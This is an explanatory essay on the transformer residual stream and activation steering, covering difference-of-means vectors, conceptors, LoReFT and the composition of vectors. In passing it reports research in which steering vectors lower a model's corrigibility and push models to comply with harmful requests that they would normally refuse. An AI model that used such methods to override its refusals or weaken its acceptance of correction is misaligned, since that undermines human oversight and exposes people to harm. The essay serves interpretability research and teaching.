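# The residual stream as the place where activation steering acts

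## What is the residual stream, and what adds up in it?

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, that a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's large language models) keeps and updates for each piece of its input text. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Activation steering adds one more vector to the model's activations while it runs, usually in the residual stream, to change what the model does without retraining it.

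The name "residual stream" and much of the thinking around it come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Adding a layer's output to its input is an older technique, which they trace to two earlier designs, highway networks and LSTMs. It had its big modern success in the residual networks of computer vision.

### The parts of a transformer

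A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The model then carries one vector per token through its layers. The number of coordinates in that vector, called the width or d, is the same at every layer of a standard transformer. It is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and up to tens of thousands in large models.

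Weights are numbers learned in training that stay the same for every input. Activations are vectors that the network computes afresh for each input, and the residual stream is one of them. Most of the computing happens in linear layers of the form Wh + b, where h is the incoming activation, W is a matrix of weights, and b is the bias, a vector that does not depend on the input. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *From Attention to Activation* that GPT-2 has biases in all its feed-forward layers, while Meta's Llama models have none.

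The layers are grouped into blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between token positions through several parallel attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a much shorter "value" vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions. The weights, called the attention pattern, come from comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each of these positions. Finally, an output matrix maps the average back to width d.

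The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically gives it four times as many entries, applies a non-linear function to each entry (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to width d.

Before either kind of layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The common version today is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies by a learned scale. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. After the last block, the unembedding linearly maps the stream to a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

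Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns only a low-rank change BA, the product of two thin matrices, to add to W. Steering leaves W unchanged and trains nothing inside the model.

### One block, then all of them

For a token whose stream vector is x, one block of a modern transformer computes

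y = x + Attn(N(x))

x′ = y + MLP(N(y))

where N is the normalisation. (Attn also takes in the normalised vectors of earlier positions, which the notation hides.) The plain x in the first line and the plain y in the second are the important part. The layer works on a normalised copy, while the vector itself passes through untouched and only picks up an addition.

Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. It normalised the stream itself after each addition, which rescaled everything accumulated so far. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) compares the two and reports that pre-norm has become more common in recent large models, mostly because it makes very deep networks easier to train.

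Now substitute each block into the next. Write x₀ for the embedding, and a₁, m₁, a₂, m₂ and so on for the vectors that the attention and MLP layers add. After n blocks the stream is

xₙ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Every term in the sum has a coefficient of exactly one, as *Loopback Transformer* (2026) notes when comparing this rule with newer ones. (Some recent models, including *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), use a learned weighted sum instead.) The formula is exact even with normalisation, because N is part of the terms. It becomes an approximation only if N is left out of the description of what the layers compute, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, openly does for simplicity.

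The attention terms split further. Software usually lays the short result vectors of all the heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one big output matrix W, which looks like mixing. But cut W into vertical strips W₁, W₂ and so on, one per head, each as wide as that head's result. Matrix multiplication pairs each strip with its own head's result and with nothing else:

[W₁ W₂ …] · (r₁, r₂, …) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

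Running the attention heads together gives the same result as running them separately and adding their outputs. If the output layer has a bias, it belongs to no particular head, and *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) assumes an equal share for each.

For example, suppose a model has a residual stream of width two and the embedding is (1, 0). The attention layer has two heads whose results are single numbers, 1 and 0.5, and their strips of the output matrix are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each result by its strip gives (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). These sum to (0.5, 0.5), and adding that to the embedding changes the stream to (1.5, 0.5). The MLP then adds (−0.5, 1), so the next block receives (1, 1.5).

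The next block actually reads a normalised copy of the stream. The root mean square of (1, 1.5) is about 1.27, so with a learned scale of one the copy is roughly (0.78, 1.18), while the stream itself stays at (1, 1.5). The stream holds only the sum, so an embedding of (1, 0) and a single layer that added (0, 1.5) would have produced the same vector, and the next block would process it in the same way. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as compression of all earlier updates into one running state. This is also why someone outside the model can add a vector of their own and have the next layer process it as part of the total.

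### What Elhage and colleagues draw from the sum

Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel between all the layers. It does no processing itself. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Both operations are linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Normalisation is a slight exception, because most of it folds into the neighbouring matrix but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains.

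Suppose layer 2 writes a vector W_out·r to the residual stream, and layer 9 reads the stream by multiplying it by W_in. Because the stream is a sum and the read is linear, one term of what layer 9 receives is W_in·W_out·r. The product W_in·W_out acts like a set of weights running directly from layer 2 to layer 9, although the model's files contain no such matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. Their size determines how strongly layer 2's output affects what layer 9 reads, with almost no effect when the product is close to zero, however many layers lie between them.

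The unembedding reads the residual stream in the same way, so each logit is the sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from every layer, up to the scaling of the final normalisation. The embedding's contribution can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

Layers can avoid interfering with each other because the residual stream may have thousands of dimensions, while an attention head works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore easily write to separate subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions within the whole, like a plane within a room. What a layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Trained models seem to do some of this erasing. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase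 whatever activated them, and attention heads that attend to the current token and seem to subtract part of it. They present these findings only as hints.

They next conclude that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no single coordinate should mean anything in particular. If the stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model computes what it did before. This has held up well as a claim about the architecture, but it turned out to be wrong about trained models. Some of the same people showed this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), which examined a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached outlier values. They then trained a version with a normalisation that rotation doesn't affect and applied a random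 rotation to all its matrices, and its loss barely changed. So the model doesn't need its special coordinates, even though training produces them.

They suspected that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. A later test by Kaul and colleagues seems nearly to settle the question. They trained GPT-2 models with different algorithms and measured kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 when no coordinate stands out and rises with outliers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not adjust step sizes for each weight.

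The residual stream is also a bottleneck, which makes it harder to work on. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have already written to the stream is therefore a hundred times its width, and as many have yet to read from it. Their signals have to overlap. In the paper that gave the stream its name, Elhage and colleagues expect such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. They advise against studying the stream directly, which is slightly awkward for steering, and prefer to use virtual weights to analyze how layers communicate.

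The detailed analysis covers only toy models with at most two layers, which have attention but no MLP layers, biases or normalisation. If the attention patterns in these models are recorded in one run and held fixed in a second, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. This does not work for MLP layers, because they contain a non-linear function, and they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

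### Channels in a trained model

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested whether GPT-2 small keeps its messages in separate subspaces. It started with pairs of attention heads that earlier researchers had found to interact, and computed a composition score for each pair. This score quantifies the virtual-weights idea by dividing the size of the product of the two heads' matrices by the sizes of the individual matrices. When computed on whole matrices, the score did not reliably distinguish interacting heads from random ones.

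Splitting each head's matrix into its 64 simplest components with singular value decomposition revealed the signal. Each component reads along one direction of the stream and writes along one direction. A single component would then stand out, and in one head the best component scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The messages occupy one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions.

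Merullo and colleagues tested what these components carry with a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the sensible next word is "Mary". Certain "inhibition" heads reduce a later "mover" head's attention to the repeated name, and the mover head copies the other name. Deleting only the best-scoring component of an inhibition head generally weakened this effect by 7 to 14 percent. They also replaced a head's whole output with a scaled copy of that component's direction. Scaling it one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made the mover head avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. So the direction carries something like "skip the first name" or "skip the second name", and no information about the names themselves.

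Longer lists need more dimensions. In a second task, the prompt names some objects, repeats all but one of them, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. Three of these directions span a subspace in which different regions make the mover head attend to different items. At around nine or ten items, the regions become thin and start to break up. Placing the activations in the right region raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 percent, and brought accuracy on eight objects to about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four. The intervention used the position of the correct answer, so it can't be used to repair the model, but it is good evidence about what the subspace controls.

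This is probably the most concrete evidence that heads pass information through narrow channels, but it is limited in scope. Merullo and colleagues found channels that feed the queries and values of later heads but none that feed their keys. They relied on a circuit that others had already mapped in a small, very well-studied model. Part of their score also does not carry over cleanly to models with rotary position encodings, which include the Llama family.

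### Linear in what?

People often cite the linearity of the residual stream as a reason to trust steering. John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream is linear in the outputs of the layers, all with coefficient one, but not in anything that gives a researcher much leverage. Adding a vector v at layer q changes the input to each later layer, and so changes its output. Later states of the stream therefore aren't just the old states plus v, or plus some simple function of v, since the MLPs and normalisation are non-linear and attention brings in information from other tokens.

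The width-two model shows how severe this can be. We ignore normalisation and give the MLP one neuron, which outputs the first coordinate minus the second, or zero if that difference is negative. The MLP adds (−0.5, 1) times the neuron's output to the stream. When the stream is (1.5, 0.5), the neuron outputs 1, the MLP adds (−0.5, 1), and the result is (1, 1.5), as before. If we add v = (0, 1) just before the MLP, the stream there becomes (1.5, 1.5), the neuron outputs 0, and the MLP adds nothing. The block's result is then (1.5, 1.5), whereas the original result plus v would be (1, 2.5). Adding v has changed the result by (0.5, 0), which is perpendicular to v.

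Hewitt also argues that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in its layers' outputs too, with a coefficient of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. If that counts as deep linearity, every network has it. This seems right as an objection to the word, but the coefficients make a practical difference. When they are all one, an added vector remains a term in every later sum and each later layer receives it directly, whereas without residual connections it affects later layers only through the next layer's output. Hewitt allows for something like this, and suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow.

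One part of his argument depends on how he writes the block. His MLP ends with a normalisation, so he denies that its contribution is linear even in its own neurons. The pre-norm block above has no normalisation there, so its MLP's output (biases aside) is exactly a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, weighted by the neurons' activations. The output is therefore linear in this narrower sense, but that doesn't make the larger claim true, because the activations still depend non-linearly on the stream.

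Very little of this contradicts Elhage and colleagues, who say that one cannot linearise through an MLP and whose linear result for attention depends on holding the attention patterns fixed. The contributions at any layer still add up exactly to the stream, but they are not independent, because changing one also changes later ones. Hewitt advises researchers to stop citing the architecture as a justification for steering and to judge each method by its results, which he agrees are sometimes striking.

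### The linear representation hypothesis

Besides addition, steering needs directions in the stream to correspond to concepts, so that adding the "French" direction makes the text more French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this hypothesis the basis for steering vectors, which researchers usually compute by comparing activations on contrasting examples.

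The residual stream's additivity does not prove that each concept corresponds to a fixed vector. The block equations specify how layers combine their outputs, but not how those outputs encode information. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving the activation around the circle changes the model's answers predictably. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later", even though the stream is additive.

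*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for rarely specifying which version of the hypothesis they mean. The strong version holds that all features are directions, and examples like the weekdays refute it. The weak version holds that only some features are directions, which can't be refuted because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't. The survey calls for each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. Its best illustration of why is a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Whether the board was linearly represented in that model depended on how the researchers described it. A linear probe (a simple linear classifier that takes activations as its input) could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75 percent of the time.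 The same kind of probe could tell "my" discs from "yours" 99 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that are often conflated. The first is that a linear map can read a feature from the activations, which probes can show. The second is that the model's later layers use that feature to produce the output, which takes an intervention to show. Steering depends on the second claim, and a good probe score is weak evidence for it.

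The mathematical arguments for the hypothesis are also of limited help. The main ones model next-token probabilities as a softmax over the product of a final activation and the unembedding, so they cover only the last layer. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list explaining this mismatch as an open problem.

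## Why do researchers intervene in the residual stream?

The residual stream became the usual place to steer largely because of three papers from 2022 and 2023, each of which gave an easier or more reliable way to obtain useful vectors. Researchers also give general reasons for steering there, which are mostly sound, but several apply just as well to other places in the model.

### From searching for vectors to subtracting activations

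Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether adding one vector could make GPT-2 small write any given sentence without changing its weights. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations. They then adjusted the vector to make the sentence as probable as possible, using gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model's weights. Adding the resulting vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12 made the model reproduce the target sentence almost perfectly. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text and has a maximum of 100, was above 99 even when they added the vector only at the first token position.

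They called the result a steering vector and found that the difference between such vectors can be used to change a sentence's sentiment. They averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. When they added 1.5 times this difference to the steering vector for "the desserts were very bland", the model wrote that the desserts were very tasty.

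This method needs a separate search for every sentence, and the user has to know the sentence in advance. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed the search in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* by introducing Activation Addition, which computes the vector directly from the model's activations on a pair of prompts.

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, to continue the prompt "I love dogs" by writing about weddings. We choose one prompt related to weddings, " wedding", and one that is not, a single space. The first begins with a space because GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word. Each of these two prompts becomes two tokens because the software adds a start-of-text marker at the front.

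Next we run the model on both prompts and save the residual stream just before layer 6. If the stream had only one coordinate, the saved values might be 4 at the marker and 9 at " wedding" for the first prompt, and 4 at the marker and 2 at the space for the second. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 0 and 7. The difference at the marker is 0 because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so later tokens can't affect the marker's value.

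We then multiply the difference by a coefficient, which is the steering strength. With a coefficient of 3 we get 0 and 21. Finally we run the model on "I love dogs" as far as layer 6. This prompt has four tokens, whose stream values might be 4, 1, −3 and 2. We add our two numbers to the first two positions, which gives 4, 22, −3 and 2, and let layer 6 and everything after it run as usual. Nothing is added at "love" or "dogs", and these positions receive the change only when later attention layers look back at "I". In symbols, the stream h at the chosen positions becomes

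h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the saved activations and c is the coefficient.

Turner and colleagues tried a vector of this kind, made from "weddings" and a space, at every layer of GPT-2 XL. The unsteered model wrote about weddings roughly 2 percent of the time. Adding the vector at layer 6 worked best, raising the rate to over 90 percent, and the rate declined at later layers. They write that the middle layers generally work best, although layer 6 is early in a 48-layer model. A vector made from "Love" and "Hate" changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

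A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, complain that Activation Addition does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, and they average over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the residual stream at the letter and compute

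v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where n is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations from pair i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of each kind. This is the difference of means, which has become the standard recipe. The right-hand side also works for two sets of examples that don't come in pairs. Pairing helps because the questions are the same on both sides, so most of what they contribute cancels. The letters cancel too, but only if the answer showing the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

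Contrastive Activation Addition adds v, times a multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested it on seven behaviours in chat versions of Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 when they added the vector and 0.45 when they subtracted it. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector, which fits poorly with their claim that the method consistently steers every behaviour they tested.

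Steering has since become a research field of its own. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for the word "steer" in abstracts from NeurIPS and the main computational linguistics conferences found 3 papers in 2020 and 188 in 2025, though such a search also catches papers that use the word in another sense.

### Testing the reasons for the choice

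People most often point out that every later layer reads the residual stream, and that an added vector stays in the sum. These can't be the only things that matter, because Subramani and colleagues got better results in the middle of the model than at the very beginning, where the most layers are still to come. Vectors added in the middle reached a BLEU score of 100, compared with 34 for vectors added to the embedding and 6.7 for vectors added right before the unembedding.

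The score is lowest when no layers are left after the vector is added, because the vector then raises and lowers the same logits by the same amounts at every position. A constant preference for certain words can't determine their order. The score is also low at the embedding, but a lack of later layers can't explain this, since all twelve blocks come after it. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding holds only low-level information about words. A steering vector seems to need both later layers to process it and a stream that already represents the kind of thing the vector is about.

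Researchers also intervene in the residual stream because its width is constant, so a vector from one layer can be added at any other. But the outputs of attention and MLP layers also have width d before they join the stream, so width alone doesn't favour the stream over them. The stream's advantage is closer to what *Weight Patching* (2026) calls a common coordinate system, shared by attention heads and individual MLP neurons. Whether a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer has to be tested experimentally.

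Panickssery and colleagues took steering vectors from layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers, and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. They also mention that the residual stream's vectors generally grow exponentially in size through the model, so adding the same vector makes a smaller relative change at later layers. This must weaken late steering somewhat, but gradual growth doesn't explain a sudden drop very well. The directions therefore seem to carry over to neighbouring layers and some earlier ones, but not through the whole model.

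Researchers can also measure a vector at the same place where they will add it. This gives it a sensible size as well as a direction, because adding μ⁺ − μ⁻ to activations whose average is μ⁻ moves their average to μ⁺. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures and adds the vector in the same block and at the same token position, just before the answer. Panickssery and colleagues measure it at an answer letter but add it at every position of the response.

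A vector that matches the average may not suit each input, because it moves every activation by the same amount, including those that already had the desired property. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites studies in which vectors computed in advance fitted individual inputs poorly, generalised badly to other kinds of text, or pushed activations into an unusual range. A direction that works for reading the stream may also fail to steer it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes experiments on language models with adapters that let them process images. The experimenters computed directions for particular words and added them at the positions of image tokens, with a strength proportional to the average size of the stream there. In the versions built on Qwen models, they could read words from the stream with these directions, but no strength of steering changed the output. Measuring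 where one steers is a good rule for choosing a vector, but it is a weak reason for choosing the stream because one can do this with any activation.

Software also makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. A forward hook is a function that runs when a chosen part of the network finishes and can replace that part's output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which hooks on the outputs of three layers add emotion vectors at every token position and at every step of generation. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so "after layer 5" and "before layer 6" refer to the same place.

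Hooks also work on attention and MLP layers, so they are a weak reason to choose the residual stream. A stronger reason is that the residual stream gives researchers fewer places to try. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 blocks but 1,024 attention heads. Panickssery and colleagues count not having to search through the heads first as an advantage of their method.

### How reversible is it?

Steering doesn't change the weights, so removing the hook restores the original model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, notes that researchers can repeat the same computation with and without the intervention. Any difference in the output must then come from the intervention.

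Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and reversibility is a large part of their argument. They rate each method on eight criteria, using results from earlier papers. The table gives their ratings for steering with difference vectors and for three alternatives. "Specificity" means changing the intended behaviour without affecting others. "Mixed" can also mean that a question is little studied or that the answer depends heavily on the task.

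| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompting | Difference-vector steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Composability | Poor | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Specificity | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Generalisation | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Reliability | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Compute efficiency | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good |
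| Usability | Poor | Poor | Good | Mixed |

Among the methods in the table, reversibility separates steering only from full fine-tuning, since a user can detach a LoRA module or delete a prompt just as easily. The reversibility rating is based on how the methods work and depends little on experiments. Ostermann and colleagues say that assessing it is often trivial. In practice, reversibility is limited because text that the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation after the vector is removed, and the model continues from it.

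The mixed ratings are more useful to someone deciding whether to steer. Vectors often transfer to new prompts but are sometimes brittle. Users have to find a layer and a strength by trial, and often only a narrow range of strengths works. Ostermann and colleagues rate composability, meaning how well several changes work together, as mixed for the other two families of steering as well. One of these learns its interventions by training, and the other takes them from a learned dictionary of features. The ratings are judgements about the literature rather than measurements on a shared test, and they call them indicative rather than definitive.

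### Is adding a vector a primitive?

Researchers edit the residual stream in several ways. One is to add a fixed vector, which looks like a natural primitive, in the programming sense of an elementary operation from which people build more complicated ones. Most of the other edits are not fixed additions. In the table below, h is the stream's vector at one layer and one token position.

| Operation | New value of h | Does every input get the same change? |
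|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h + αv | Yes |
| Removing a direction u of length one | h − (h·u)u | No |
| Multiplying by a matrix | βCh | No |
| Patching in a saved activation s | s | No |
| Low-rank edit (LoReFT) | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Only if W = R |

It is useful to distinguish edits by whether the added part stays the same when h changes. Being an addition doesn't distinguish them, because any new value h′ trivially equals h + (h′ − h).

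To remove a direction, we compute h·u, which measures how far h extends along u, and subtract that much of u. A token with a value of 3 along u loses 3u, while a token with a value of −1 gains u. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses adding and removing side by side on a direction that separates languages. To steer, the experimenters add a multiple of the average distance between the source language and the target language, so every input gets the same change. To remove the direction, they use

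h − ((h − μ)·u)u

where μ is the average activation. This sets the value along u to its average, whereas the simpler formula sets it to zero.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiply the stream by a matrix. They record n activations while the model performs a task, stack them as the rows of a matrix X, and compute

R = XᵀX/n and C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. (This R has no connection with the one in LoReFT.) R describes how strongly the activations extend in each direction. In a direction where R has strength λ, the conceptor C multiplies h by λ/(λ + a⁻²). At an aperture of 0.1, which worked best in their tests, a direction of strength 900 keeps 90 percent of its value and a direction of strength 1 keeps about 1 percent. So the matrix preserves the directions that the task uses and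 shrinks the rest.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, conceptors made the model give the correct antonym 52 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for addition. For naming a country's capital, the figures were 82 and 32 percent. This comparison is a bit unfair to addition, because the added vector was the average activation on the task, with nothing subtracted. Subtracting a general average beforehand raised addition to 31 percent on antonyms and 64 percent on capitals, and conceptors to 53 and 85 percent, which narrowed the gap. Conceptors also need more storage. At a width of 4,096, a conceptor takes up 67 megabytes, while a steering vector at the same precision takes about 16 kilobytes.

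Postmus and Abreu propose to avoid the extra multiplication by merging C into the next layer's query, key and value matrices. In a pre-norm transformer this would change the result, because the stream also carries h past those matrices to later layers, and that copy would not be multiplied by C.

*Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) summarises a proof by Shashwat Singh, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues about maps of the form Wh + b, which multiply an activation h by a matrix W and add a vector b. If the goal is only to give one group of activations the same average as another, the map that changes the activations least leaves W as the identity and adds the difference between the two means. Matching the groups' spread and the correlations between their coordinates as well generally requires a different W.

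Patching replaces h entirely. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) runs the model on one addition problem and saves the stream after a chosen block at the last token. It then runs the model on a second problem, overwrites the stream at the same point with the saved vector, and checks whether the model answers with the first problem's sum. *Represented but misread* goes further and joins the early layers of one training checkpoint to the later layers of another, which amounts to patching the whole stream at every token position.

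LoReFT is a representation fine-tuning (ReFT) method. Ostermann and colleagues count ReFT as steering, although it involves training. LoReFT changes the residual stream vector h along a few directions, which are the rows of a matrix R. The rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so Rh gives the current values of h along those directions. Wh + b computes new values from h, and Rᵀ writes the difference between the new and current values back to the stream. Training sets R, W and b, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

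Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream moves all activations by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change at the place where it is added. Suppose two tokens have stream vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the first minus the second is (2, −1). Adding (2, 0) to both gives (5, 1) and (3, 2), and the difference is still (2, −1). Removing the first coordinate from the original vectors gives (0, 1) and (0, 2), which are closer together, and patching the same vector into both tokens makes them identical. No number of fixed additions at that place can reproduce a removal or a patch.

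The LoReFT formula includes the other four operations as special cases. If W = R, it reduces to h + Rᵀb, which is an ordinary steering vector. If W and b are both zero, it removes the directions in R from h. If R is the full identity matrix, it becomes Wh + b, which covers conceptors and, with W = 0, patching. Adding a vector is elementary in the sense that it is simple and easy to undo, but the other operations cannot be built from it. The residual stream has a better claim to be called a primitive, since all five operations require only reading h at one point and writing back a new value.

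### Adding several vectors at once

Adding two fixed vectors at the same layer, in either order, has the same effect as adding their sum. The resulting behaviours do not necessarily combine as neatly, because the later layers are not linear. Some earlier studies found that the vectors interfered with each other, while others had modest success combining them.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that poor choices of layer and strength were to blame. They computed difference-of-means vectors for three attributes: the language of the response, its conciseness, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The language vectors came from 260 sentences in each of ten languages, and the conciseness vector came from 540 pairs of prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise".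 They scaled every vector to length one before applying the strength, so the strength alone determined the size of the steering vector.

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion. They first tried each attribute alone at four layers and five strengths, with 70 prompts per condition. Language steering worked best at the earliest layer and almost never worked at the last. The other two attributes generally did best at the second layer. They then added each vector at the layer that suited it. In the smaller Llama model, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. The Qwen models needed strengths of 40 to 80 because their activations differ in scale.

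The score for a combination is the harmonic mean of its parts, so a low value in any part lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The language part is the share of responses that a classifier assigns to the target language with over 95 percent probability. Another model rates relevance, and conciseness is the fraction by which the response got shorter. If these scores were 1, 0.8 and 0.4, the ordinary average would be 0.73 but the harmonic mean would be 0.63.

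Steering for language and conciseness together generally had a lower average score than a plain instruction in the prompt, and its results varied widely between languages. Language combined with compliance beat prompting in all four models, and so did all three attributes together, though with even more variation. Kang and colleagues conclude that simply adding the vectors can work when each has its own layer and strength. Their results support this, but the comparison with prompting favors steering whenever compliance is involved, because the prompted models often refused and therefore scored low. Prompting usually worked better for language and conciseness, the only combination in which refusal plays no part.

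They also conjecture that perpendicular vectors combine well because neither overwrites the other. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to zero for all three pairs of attributes, except for a slight positive value between language and conciseness in late layers. Some results for individual languages fit the conjecture. In the larger Qwen model, adding the compliance vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, whose vectors were the most similar to the compliance vector in late layers.

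This is suggestive, but we would also expect a similarity near zero by chance. *Steering the Language Axis* uses random directions in its control experiments because, in a stream of width 2,048, they are almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The overlap between language and conciseness also appears mainly in late layers, while Kang and colleagues added their vectors in early and middle layers. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the relationship as imperfect.

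## What happens to a vector after it is added?

The residual stream carries an added vector forward unchanged, while later layers change their outputs in response to it. In experiments that separate the vector's direct effect from the effect of these changes, the changes usually account for much of the result.

### Following the vector layer by layer

Take any attention or MLP layer, count its normalisation as part of it, and call the whole thing F. The layer changes the stream from h to h + F(h). If we add v just before the layer, the stream after it is h + v + F(h + v), which differs from the original by

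v + [F(h + v) − F(h)]

The plain v arrives by the skip path, the route on which the stream passes a layer untouched. The bracket is the layer's response.

This is exact, but the bracket is awkward to follow through dozens of layers, so we approximate it. The Jacobian J of a layer is a table of rates of change, with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate. An entry of 2 in row 5 and column 3 means that a small increase in input coordinate 3 raises output coordinate 5 by twice as much. For a small v, the bracket is roughly Jv, so the difference after the layer is (I + J)v, where I is the identity matrix. The next layer acts on this difference in the same way, and after n layers the change in the stream is

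Δ ≈ (I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)v

For two layers this multiplies out to

v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

These terms are the vector itself, each layer's response to the vector, and layer 2's response to layer 1's response. Twenty blocks contain forty layers and give 2⁴⁰ terms, about a trillion, so nobody traces them one by one. (For attention layers, h and v have to stand for the vectors at all token positions together, because the output at one position depends on the others.)

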